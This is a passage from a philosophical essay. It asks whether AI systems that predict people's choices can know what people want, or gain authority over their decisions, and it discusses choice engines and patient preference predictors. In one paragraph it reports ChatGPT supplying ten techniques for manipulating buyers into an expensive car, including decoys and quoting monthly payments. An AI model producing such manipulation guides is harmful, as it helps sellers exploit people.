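Shemmer asks what standard the adviser should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. Likewise, an informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just be unkind. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which the account was supposed to define. A separate theory of well-being would avoid the circularity, but an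 adviser who recommended whatever was best according to that theory would no longer be telling us what the person wants.

Shemmer himself proposes that the adviser may give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, because someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. He considers an informed self who converts to a religion when the facts permit this but don't require it. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but that would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint, so the convert can't justifiably want it for him. Shemmer thinks this proposal is the best interpretation of Railton's account, but argues that it falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. It may work better as an account of endorsement, since it at least requires the advice to make sense from the person's own standpoint.

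Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser. The reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted.

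David Enoch (2005), quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, asks why anyone would consult an informed self at all. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and checking the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good, why should informed wanting count for more than ordinary wanting? Sobel has since replied that information lets a person respond to the option as it is, rather than as she imagines it. A professor who pictures a job in Los Angeles as beaches and prestige has not yet responded to the actual job. This seems a good reason to correct his mistakes about the job, but a weaker reason to consult a version of him with decades more experience and different tastes.

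### The rational agent inside the person

Behavioural economists face a similar problem when they try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "purifying" preferences. The economist starts with a person's inconsistent choices, removes the effects of poor information, inattention and weak self-control, and treats what is left as what the person really wants. Infante and his co-authors argue that this method treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Psychologists have plenty of evidence of the distortions, but that is not evidence of a rational agent underneath.

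In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent", Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the food is displayed. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has the same tastes but unlimited information, attention and self-control. The SuperReasoner might still want cake more when the cake is in front. The customer need not have got any fact wrong or reasoned badly, so correcting his mistakes would not give him a preference that stays the same across displays. They would reject the earlier account of the biased canteen customer, and ask why his values for cake and fruit count as real while the effect of the display counts as an error.

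Defenders of behavioural economics have answered in different ways. Daniel Hausman, the critic of revealed preference, replied in the same year that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. An economist can say that the man with the petrol would have chosen differently if he had known what was in the bottle, without claiming anything else about him.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that ranks options using people's choices, without looking for hidden preferences. They set aside choices people make while misunderstanding their options, and rank one option above another only if the remaining choices don't conflict. If a customer sees both cake and fruit clearly but switches between them when the display changes, the method leaves the two unranked.

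Cass Sunstein, a longtime defender of "nudges" (changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forcing them), answered Sugden in 2018 by separating easy cases from hard ones. Some people already know what they want and need help getting it, like a driver using satellite navigation. Others recognise that they lack self-control and welcome help with it. But Sunstein accepts that a nudge sometimes shapes the preference people later use to judge it, and that there is then no single answer to whether they are better off by their own judgment.

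These answers leave much of behavioural economics intact, because many mistakes, such as new credit card holders incurring late fees, are easy to identify. But on these answers, some inconsistent choices have no consistent preference behind them, and any "true preference" a system reported in those cases would be partly made up.

### Preferences built from values and reasons

If people don't have a complete set of preferences, something else has to explain their choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. They criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and aims to satisfy them. Developers take this approach when they ask people which of two language model responses is better, then train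 the model to produce responses that would score well. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that such methods treat people's preferences as alike and unchanging.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference contains very little information. It ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Values such as honesty, beauty and health contain more, because calling something honest both describes and evaluates it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick". Li (2026) contrasts them with "thin" concepts such as "good" and "bad" in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*.

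Reasons matter most when circumstances change. Suppose the professor declines the job, and a system records that he prefers Harvard to Los Angeles. The next year, after his students have left, he gets a similar offer from San Diego. He may now want to go if he stayed out of loyalty to them, but he probably won't if he stayed because he can't bear the heat. The recorded preference is the same in both cases, so the system can't use it to predict what he will want.

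Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The professor first evaluates each job by each of his values. He then tries to commensurate the values, or weigh them against one another, which may or may not produce a ranking. Finally, he acts on whatever ranking he has. Suppose he scores Los Angeles at 9 for interesting work and 3 for loyalty, and Harvard at 5 and 8. If the two values count equally, Harvard wins 13 to 12. If interesting work counts double, Los Angeles wins 21 to 18. Modelling him with a standard utility function means assuming that he has a definite rate of exchange between the two values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often have such a rate when they buy groceries or plan a trip, but may not when they face a serious practical or moral dilemma.

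A system that modelled the professor in this way would have to represent several things that a choice forecaster can leave out:

- what each value means to him, such as whether loyalty requires seeing his students through their degrees or only writing them references;
- how he weighs his values in this kind of decision, and his reasons for doing so;
- which options he has not ranked at all;
- the limits on his time, attention and knowledge, so that the system doesn't mistake his errors for values;
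- how his values change, whether through learning, reflection, deliberate effort or getting used to his circumstances.

Options he has not ranked are different from options he ranks equally. If the two jobs were exactly tied, an extra $500 a year from Los Angeles would make him choose it. If he can't compare them, the $500 probably won't help him decide. A single number for each option can represent a tie but not a missing ranking, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using partial rankings, or a separate score for each value.

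With such a model, a system could in principle work out what the professor would want if he had no false beliefs and had thought for longer, but the model would be hard to build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal people's values, and suggest that language models could help, because they have learned roughly how people use words like "helpful". But the way English speakers use "loyal" doesn't show how much loyalty matters to one professor, and digital twins often miss what is distinctive in one person's views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited mental resources, and think this may avoid the problem of the anti-rational customer. That seems plausible, but it is another assumption that people's behaviour can't establish.

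"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than simply carry out each user's considered wishes. Who has the right to decide for someone is a separate question.

Reflection may also fail to produce a settled answer, even when neither the person nor the method is at fault. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone could understand both lives well and still be unable to say which is better. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly suggests that if Sobel's advisers, who are informed versions of the same person, recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. Li cites two experiments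 by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference. In other cases the choice changes what the person values. After ten years in Los Angeles the professor may care more about his new methods and less about teaching, and after ten more years at Harvard the opposite may be true. He might endorse his decision either way, without being better informed in either case.

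### Prediction without an answer key

On the informed-desire account and Railton's, what counts as the professor's endorsed wish depends on a process he has usually not gone through. On the most demanding versions, he could never complete it, because nobody can live every life open to them. Frankfurt's account comes closest to providing a record of the endorsed wish, because the professor can say today which desire he wants to act on. But his answer is a self-report, and he might be as wrong about his motives as the people who thought urgency determined which emails they wanted help with.

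Researchers could put people through part of the process and see what they conclude, but they would still have to interpret the results. If the professor spends a year in Los Angeles and comes back wanting the job, he may have learned what the work is like, or he may have become someone who likes it. Researchers would also have to choose an account of endorsement before scoring any system. A system that predicted "decline" would be right on Frankfurt's account and wrong on the other two, even if everyone agreed on the facts about the professor.

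## Whether better prediction gives authority over someone's interests

Suppose the professor with the job offer has an assistant that reads his email, has a record of three earlier offers he turned down, and forecasts his decisions more reliably than he can. It recommends that he take the job in Los Angeles. Someone might argue that he ought to follow the recommendation, because:

1. The system predicts the professor's choices better than he does.
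2. The best predictor of his choices knows best what he wants.
3. Whoever knows best what he wants can best serve his interests.
4. He should defer to whoever can best serve his interests.

If the choice is only between his judgement and the system's, it follows that he should defer to the system. *Deference* here means letting the system's judgement replace his own rather than weighing it as evidence. A stronger conclusion would be that the system has *authority* over him, meaning the right to decide what he does. Ignoring it would then be a kind of disobedience as well as a mistake.

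### Predicting people better than they predict themselves

People are often bad at predicting their own behaviour. Almost none of the employees who planned to raise their retirement contributions did so, and predicting "no change" for everyone would have been more accurate than relying on their plans.

In other settings, it is harder to predict people better than they predict themselves. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated their own survey answers more often than the best digital twins matched those answers, so a participant who predicted she would give the same answers again would have been more accurate than her twin.

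A person can also react to a forecast once she hears it. If an assistant tells a contrary diner what he will order, he can order something else. The assistant might still predict him perfectly if he doesn't hear its forecasts. So a system may predict a person's spending better than she does but not her answers to a survey, or it may predict her better only while she doesn't know the forecast.

The best predictor of a person's choices may not be the best guide to what that person wants, as earlier examples showed. The smart pantry would correctly predict that its owner will finish the large bags, and Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement, picked political tweets that users liked less than those in the chronological feed.

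A defender of the argument can answer this by imagining a future assistant that usually predicts the professor's endorsed wishes correctly, even though there is no answer key to prove it. But if the argument fails even for that assistant, it also fails for existing ones.

### From what someone wants to what is good for her

Ruth is retired and spends her evenings writing a history of her village. The work is lonely, she frets about it, and perhaps a dozen people will read the book. She would be much more cheerful if she joined the local choir. But she has thought about this carefully and still wants to finish the book.

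Whether finishing it is good for her depends on the theory of welfare. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Book or choir? | What a helper has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | Pleasure and freedom from suffering | Choir | How each would make her feel |
| Desire-based | Getting what one wants, or would want if informed | Book | What she wants |
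| Objective-list | Things like health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, whether or not one wants them | Depends on how achievement weighs against friendship | What belongs on the list, and how to weigh it |

A hedonist would want a forecast of how much Ruth will enjoy her evenings. Suppose she wants to write, but would rate her evenings 4 out of 10 if she writes and 7 if she sings. A system that identified her wishes perfectly and protected her writing time would make each evening three points worse. On an objective-list theory, her wishes might count for something, because running one's own life can be on the list, but knowing her wishes would not reveal what else is on it.

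Inferring a person's interests from their wants works best on a desire-based theory, but even there the inference isn't automatic. Derek Parfit imagined someone who meets a seriously ill stranger, hopes he will recover, and never hears of him again. If he recovers, her wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that her life goes any better. Similarly, the donor who gives £50 out of duty gets what he wants but is £50 worse off. A desire theorist has to say which wants bear on a person's own good, and even a perfectly accurate list of the person's wants wouldn't show which ones those are.

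Someone may also know what is good for Ruth without being able to provide it. Her sister may know all her wishes, but if Ruth breaks her hip, a surgeon she has just met will help her more.

People who could help Ruth may not want to. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. ChatGPT gave ten techniques, including showing buyers much more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the price, and adding a slightly worse car as a decoy. A system that could predict which of these would work on Ruth could warn her about them, but a dealer could use the same system to sell her the car.

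### When to follow someone else's orders

Even if a system could and would serve someone's interests best, that might not mean she should obey it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

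Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's conditions for authority, of which the central one is the *normal justification thesis*. Roughly, someone has authority over a person if she would act more in line with her own reasons by following his instructions than she otherwise would.

Suppose Lena is crossing a glacier with a guide. She has reason to stay alive and to reach the hut before dark. The guide can spot weak snow that she can't, so she will do better on both counts if she ropes up and turns left when he tells her to. His instructions replace her own judgment about the route. If she obeyed only when she already agreed, she would risk falling into crevasses she had failed to notice.

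Raz's account supports deferring to whoever can best serve one's interests, but only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This limit is his *independence condition*. On other matters, a person may have good reason to make her own decision even though someone else would make a better one.

Marriage is a plausible case where better prediction doesn't give authority. If a matching system could pick a husband for Lena with an 80% chance of a happy marriage, and she had a 60% chance picking one herself, she might still reasonably turn the system down. According to Kirby, Raz thinks that people partly define what is valuable for them through the projects and relationships they take on. If so, Lena would value her marriage partly because she chose it, and the 80% figure doesn't measure that.

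The condition doesn't protect every decision. Few people define themselves by their choice of index fund, so someone who lets an adviser pick one loses little. The professor's job offer is a mixed case, because he may care a good deal about having chosen his career himself but not at all about who works out the tax on his moving expenses.

Raz also requires an authority to base its instructions on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the person. The smart pantry does not meet this requirement because it orders whatever it expects its owner to eat. Any system that only forecasts choices also fails, even when its recommendations happen to suit the person.

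In his 2006 article Raz adds that "to exist authorities must be knowable", because people can't reliably benefit from an authority unless they can form reliable beliefs about who has it. Lena can look at her guide's certificate and ask how many clients he has brought home, but the professor has no comparable way to check an assistant's record on endorsed wishes.

Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and Kirby argues that parts of Raz's work support it while others conflict with it. Kirby says that without it, Raz can't claim that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgement. Dropping the requirement would also do little for the professor, because the assistant might then have authority over him, but he couldn't tell whether it did.

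Stephen Darwall has a more basic objection, that giving good guidance doesn't confer a right to give orders. He imagines a financial expert whose instructions about his retirement he would do well to treat as binding. Ignoring her might be foolish, but she still has no right to order him to save. Star and Delmas explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that Darwall instead proposes a "second-personal" account, which bases authority on people's standing to make demands of one another.

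Darwall seems right about the expert. A follower of Raz could reply that the expert's client still has excellent reason to do as she directs, and that someone deciding whether to follow an AI needs to know whether they have such a reason. But this reply gives up the bolder conclusion that the expert, or the AI, has authority, and claims only that a sensible person would take the advice.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

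In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers a similar choice about beliefs. Lange asks whether an AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons or be added to them if the system is more accurate than human experts in some field.

The argument for replacing doctors is based on track records. Suppose a system classifies 90 scans in 100 correctly and a doctor classifies 80 correctly. If she always adopts the system's classification, she will be right 90 times. If she uses her own judgment on a random half of the scans, she will be right about 85 times. Relying on her own judgment for any random share of the scans makes her less accurate.

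Lange rejects this view, which he calls AI preemptionism. Even a very accurate system can miss something the doctor knows, and its success may lead her to assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. It may also show none of the hesitation or confusion that would make her doubt a colleague. If the system gives no reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own has none to support its conclusion.

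He prefers to treat the output as one weighty reason among the others she has. On his account she should withhold or revisit her deference if

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable,
- she has evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error,
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
- she has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

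Otherwise she should defer. On either view, a doctor who finds none of these four problems will adopt the system's verdict, so the two views are closer than they first appear. But Lange's view requires her to stay alert enough to look for the problems, which he thinks will also help keep her skills from fading.

Lange writes about expert questions, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. If the question is instead what a person would stand by wanting, his conditions nearly always imply that she should not defer to the system. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on choices and survey answers, so the systems have not proved reliable at predicting which wishes she would endorse. She will also often know something the system doesn't, such as what a friend said to her last night, though how much weight this deserves depends on how often she is right when she and the system disagree.

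Beliefs alone also cannot settle a decision. A patient who fully accepts that she has a tumour, and that 70% of people like her choose surgery, still has to decide whether to have the operation.

### The smoker who resolves to quit

Martin has smoked for twenty years, and on Sunday he resolves to stop. A system with good data on similar smokers predicts a 90% chance that he will smoke again within a month. On day twelve he buys a packet. If his resolution was a forecast, the system's forecast was more accurate.

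Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a reason to think that Martin's answer about whether he would smoke wasn't a prediction. When someone asks himself what he will do, he normally answers by considering what to do. Martin thought about his cough, his children and how much he enjoys smoking, and then decided. He could instead have looked at his past attempts to quit and concluded that he would be smoking by the end of the month, much as he might conclude that it will rain. But then he would have treated himself as someone whose behaviour he can only observe, and he would not have decided anything.

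Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he approaches the table, he finds that yesterday's resolution doesn't hold him back. Whether he keeps the resolution is still up to him, so he has to decide again, even if he also regards it as a fact about his psychology and wonders how strong it will prove to be.

It is less clear what Martin should believe about his chances. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić argues that someone who resolves to do something difficult can rationally believe that he will do it, even against the evidence, if doing it is up to him. Marušić defends this against the charge of wishful thinking by arguing that Martin has to settle what he will do by weighing reasons for acting, whereas everyone else has to go by the evidence.

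Marušić's proviso may not hold for a heavy smoker like Martin, because if he is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, quitting may not be up to him in the way the proviso requires. He could take a more cautious view and resolve to quit while expecting to fail, as a golfer can try to hole a long putt that she expects to miss. On either view, a 90% chance of relapse does not give him a reason to want to smoke.

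Deferring to the forecast could even keep him smoking. Suppose, for simplicity, that each attempt to quit has a 10% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. The system would be right to predict failure each time, but over ten attempts his chance of succeeding at least once would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If he skipped each attempt because the system predicted failure, he would never quit.

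Martin can still use the forecast as evidence. He might respond by getting nicotine patches or staying away from the pub for a while. Other people can rely on it more directly. His life insurer does not decide whether he smokes, so it should use the 90% forecast.

### Living by one's values and having the final say

Suppose the system also controls Martin's bank card. It has correctly worked out that he would stand by quitting, so on day twelve it declines his cigarette purchase.

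Whether blocking the payment respects Martin's autonomy depends on what autonomy means. David Enoch's *Autonomy as Non-Alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022) distinguishes non-alienation, which is living by one's own values, from sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's life. Blocking the payment helps Martin live by his values but takes away his final say. If the system let the payment through, he would keep the final say but use it to do something he rejects.

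A system that knew people's endorsed wishes could do a lot to support autonomy in the first sense. It is much harder to see how this knowledge could entitle the system to the final say, because that entitlement doesn't depend on being right, and Martin has it even when he chooses badly.

Martin can sometimes have both by asking for the block himself. Most participants in the phone experiment did something like this when they limited their own screen time. But on day twelve he may say he has changed his mind. Someone then has to decide whether Sunday's instruction should override today's, and even perfect predictions of both instructions would not settle that.

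### The case for deferring more

People who keep the final say over their choices can harm themselves, and the harm may not appear for years. Sunstein calls the harms that people impose on their future selves *internalities*. He cites research by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price of the car.

Suppose an efficient car costs $3,000 more than the alternative and saves $6,000 in fuel, after discounting for the delay. A buyer like those in the study would value the saving at $960 to $2,340, so she would choose the alternative and end up $3,000 worse off.

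Sunstein's remedy is the *choice engine*, a tool that may use AI to recommend choices based on a person's situation and preferences. Its recommendations need not reflect that person's impatience. For example, it might rank cars as good, better and best for a particular buyer, or show her a single recommendation and let her see the rest if she asks.

A choice engine could also help the people who need help and leave everyone else alone, which labels and taxes do badly. Sunstein cites a study in which graphic warnings on sugary drinks had less effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them. The average participant would have paid about $1 not to see the warnings.

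This is a better case for deference than the four-premise argument because it doesn't use a forecast of someone's choices as a guide to what she wants. Sunstein's engines would recommend what a person would choose with the relevant information and without biases, which is close to her endorsed wish. He would usually leave her free to ignore the recommendation, but he calls the case for freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large enough harms to people's future selves could overcome.

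Deferring can also be a sensible use of one's own judgement. Kirby quotes Raz's point that people who follow an authority still rely on themselves, because they judge whom to follow. Someone who lets a reliable system manage her pension, insurance and electricity tariff may have more time for the decisions she cares about. If she makes every decision herself, she may make most of them badly, and insisting that she do so would not help her.

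It is hard to tell a bias from a preference. Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence on whether car buyers overlook fuel costs is mixed. Other studies have found that buyers do respond to petrol prices, and that more information about fuel economy doesn't change which cars they buy. Some may just want a faster car. A choice engine would have to work out whether each buyer overlooked fuel costs or considered them and cared less about them.

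On some views, even a buyer who plainly neglects her future may not be making a mistake. Sunstein raises the possibility that a person is a series of selves, so the buyer might regard her self in ten years as somebody else. For the purposes of his paper, he accepts that she is one person and should give proper weight to her later years. Most people would probably agree, but this is a philosophical assumption that records of car purchases could not confirm.

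Sunstein also lists practical dangers. An engine might know too little about its users, language models show some human biases, and a self-interested company could use an engine to exploit people's weaknesses. Sunstein's more recent paper, *Liberal AI* (2026), still argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity while correcting people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards against manipulation.

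### Asking questions instead of steering

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) replies to Sunstein's *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), a shorter version of the same case. He agrees that people face more decisions than they can handle. Without help they may lose *agency*, the ability to act effectively. But if a system increasingly supplies the priorities that govern their choices, they lose *autonomy*, by which he means ownership of their judgements. Someone can lose autonomy in this sense with every option still open to her, so it is closer to Enoch's idea of living by one's own values than to having the final say.

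Koralus asks whom the choice engine would serve. A health agency might want to show someone a gruesome warning as she reaches for a fizzy drink, but he doubts that she would buy an assistant that did this. He concludes that personalised nudges mostly make sense if someone other than the user controls the system. The phone experiment suggests that he overstates this, since many people do want help resisting temptation. But the participants had chosen their limits themselves, which is different from having a system decide that they need limits.

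Personalisation also makes nudges harder to criticise in public. If everyone sees the same warning label, people can discuss it and campaign against it. If one person sees a warning, her neighbour sees a discount and a third person sees nothing, none of them can tell what the policy is. Sunstein says public officials should be transparent about nudges, so Koralus thinks personalised nudges fail by Sunstein's own standard. A law requiring companies to publish the rules their engines follow would help, but it would not give the public a shared experience.

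His other objection, which bears most directly on prediction, is that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. The professor may not know how much loyalty matters to him until he has to choose between his students and a job he would love. If an assistant steers him away from such choices, it may also shape the standards by which he later judges its advice. Its forecasts could then become more accurate because he had changed to fit them. This worry is serious for decisions about careers and marriages, but much less so for purchases such as refrigerators, from which few people learn much about themselves.

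Brendan McCord makes a related argument against Sunstein in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He points out that somebody has to define the well-informed, unbiased chooser whose preferences the engine follows, and in practice the engine would do it. He also thinks people's judgement weakens when they don't use it, an idea he takes from John Stuart Mill. Suppose someone makes good decisions 70% of the time and her engine does so 80% of the time. She starts to defer to it, gets out of practice, and a few years later makes good decisions only 60% of the time. The engine's lead has doubled, which gives her more reason to defer, even though the engine is no better than before.

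McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on an exam they took without it. The study is a good reason to worry about skills that people learn by practice, but it is weaker evidence about knowing what one wants, which may not fade the way algebra skills do.

Koralus proposes a system that asks people questions instead of steering them. He thinks a person's judgement remains her own under outside influence if that influence helps her reach a view that would survive the further questions she ought to consider. He calls this stability *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning.

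In one example, someone in a hurry uses an app to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. She would order the same thing if she considered her health and the delivery time, so her quick choice is in equilibrium. Then the app shows her a banner asking whether she has seen what is most popular today. She worries that she is missing out and orders the popular dish instead. The banner is phrased as a question and takes nothing off the menu, but it leads her to a choice she would reject after a little reflection.

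The kind of assistant Koralus has in mind might ask the professor whether he would still want to go to Los Angeles if his rival had stayed put, and whether he knows that most of his students leave in June. It could use its forecasts to pick the questions most likely to matter to him. If he changed his mind, he could give his own reasons and would not have deferred to anyone.

Asking someone questions doesn't resolve the disputes about reflection. Koralus says that we can never fully settle which questions people ought to consider, and an assistant that chose them badly could mislead the professor just as the banner misled the diner. Asking is also slow, so a person would not want it for every purchase. And it only works for people who can answer. If the professor were unconscious in hospital, someone would have to decide for him, and a prediction of what he would have said might be the best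 guide they had.

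## Predicting for patients who cannot decide

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who has a cardiac arrest at home. Paramedics restart her heart, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and a feeding tube keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

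In many countries, relatives and other surrogates who decide for an incapacitated patient should follow *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others should then act on that decision. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

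Prediction is easier to justify for S than for the professor with the job offer, who could think about it and answer for himself. S can't, and someone has to decide for her, because leaving the tube in place is also a decision. Often no option is clearly best medically, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against the condition she would live it in. Everyone involved is already guessing how she would weigh them, so a better guess takes nothing away from her. The situation is also common. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 47.4% of patients aged 65 and over needed a surrogate's involvement two days after entering hospital.

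### How well relatives guess

Researchers test surrogates using people who can still answer for themselves. They describe an illness, ask a person whether she would accept a certain treatment, and separately ask her relative to predict her answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

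Some later papers are more pessimistic. Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy seems to be close to chance. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, report that surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases. Only the upper end of that range is as bad as chance, and the lower end is much better. Howard and colleagues give an accuracy range of 54% to 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

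Describing 68% accuracy as "around chance" is too gloomy if chance means a coin toss, but relatives may add little to what a stranger could guess from the majority view. In a Swiss survey of older adults, 65.2% said they would want resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, according to *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated*. For that question, always guessing "yes" would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A surrogate who scored 68% would barely beat a stranger who knew only what most people want. This is only an illustration, because the 2006 review covered many treatments, and the majority view would be more lopsided for some than for others.

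Howard and colleagues cite studies in which earlier conversations between patients and surrogates did not improve the surrogates' predictions. Doctors predicted patients' choices even less accurately than relatives did. Deciding is also hard on the family. In one study of intensive care, a third of surrogates developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions.

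### From population data to personal records

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about what they would want in various medical situations, and record details such as their age, gender and religion. A statistical model would use the correlations between these details and people's answers to estimate what a particular patient would want. For S, the data might show that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

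*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three ways of using the prediction that Rid and Wendler considered. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Under a strong default, S's husband would have to argue against a prediction to keep her tube in place. Even when the prediction is only meant to inform discussion, doctors may treat it as the answer. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 German doctors, 55 of whom raised the risk of relying too heavily on such a tool.

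The *personalised* predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, known as the P4, would use data about S herself. Developers would further train a language model on her emails, social media posts, health records and any answers she had given to medical questionnaires. They could train it more times on the relevant material, so that a questionnaire about life support counted for more than her shopping history. The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she felt about each. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not.

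Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this proposal faces a dilemma. If S once emailed a friend about a case like her own, her family can read the email in context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but it will at best reflect what people in general want. There may be cases in between, where thousands of messages each contain a faint hint and no relative could combine them. Research on digital twins gives some reason to doubt that such hints exist, since people's social media posts did not consistently help models fill in personality questionnaires for them.

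### Tests of actual predictors

The full P4 remains untested. Its proposers say they are still working on a detailed prototype (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*). But researchers have tested simpler predictors on people who can answer for themselves.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the first test of a machine-learning version. Its researchers include Starke and Jox, two earlier critics of the P4. The study used survey data from 1,811 older Swiss adults to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used demographic facts, another used information that health records usually contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did. The best model was 70.6% accurate on held-out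 answers.

The figure of 65.2% wanting CPR comes from the same Swiss survey programme. If a similar share of these 1,811 people wanted CPR, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have improved on that by five or six percentage points.

An average score also doesn't show whose wishes the predictor gets wrong. If 70 patients in 100 want CPR and 30 don't, a crude predictor that always predicts "yes" is right for 70% of them. It scores higher than relatives who are right for 68% of the patients in each group, but it is wrong for all 30 patients who don't want CPR.

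| Who predicts | Right about the 70 who want CPR | Right about the 30 who don't | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude predictor | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Relatives | 48 | 20 | 68 |

The crude predictor is more accurate overall, but it would lead doctors to resuscitate every patient who didn't want to be resuscitated. A real predictor would do better, but one that relies on what similar people want will tend to fail people with unusual convictions, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances, and these may be the people who care most about having their wishes followed.

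Results with language models are mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in features such as expected survival, health side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. But in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng and colleagues caution that results of about 70% come from data in which patients have similar preferences, and that it is unclear whether such models can predict the choices of patients whose preferences differ.

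*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) supports that caution. The study gave language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate donated kidneys, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples made little or no consistent difference. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 76% to 82% of the time, so the examples contained information about the individual that the language models failed to use. Earp and colleagues propose training a model on the patient's data, which might work better than just showing it examples.

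None of these tests involved patients who had lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper why such a test is difficult. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and nobody can ask her now, or ever if doctors withdraw treatment and she dies. If she recovers, the illness may have changed how she would answer. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing the predictions with what those people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

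### Preferences that change

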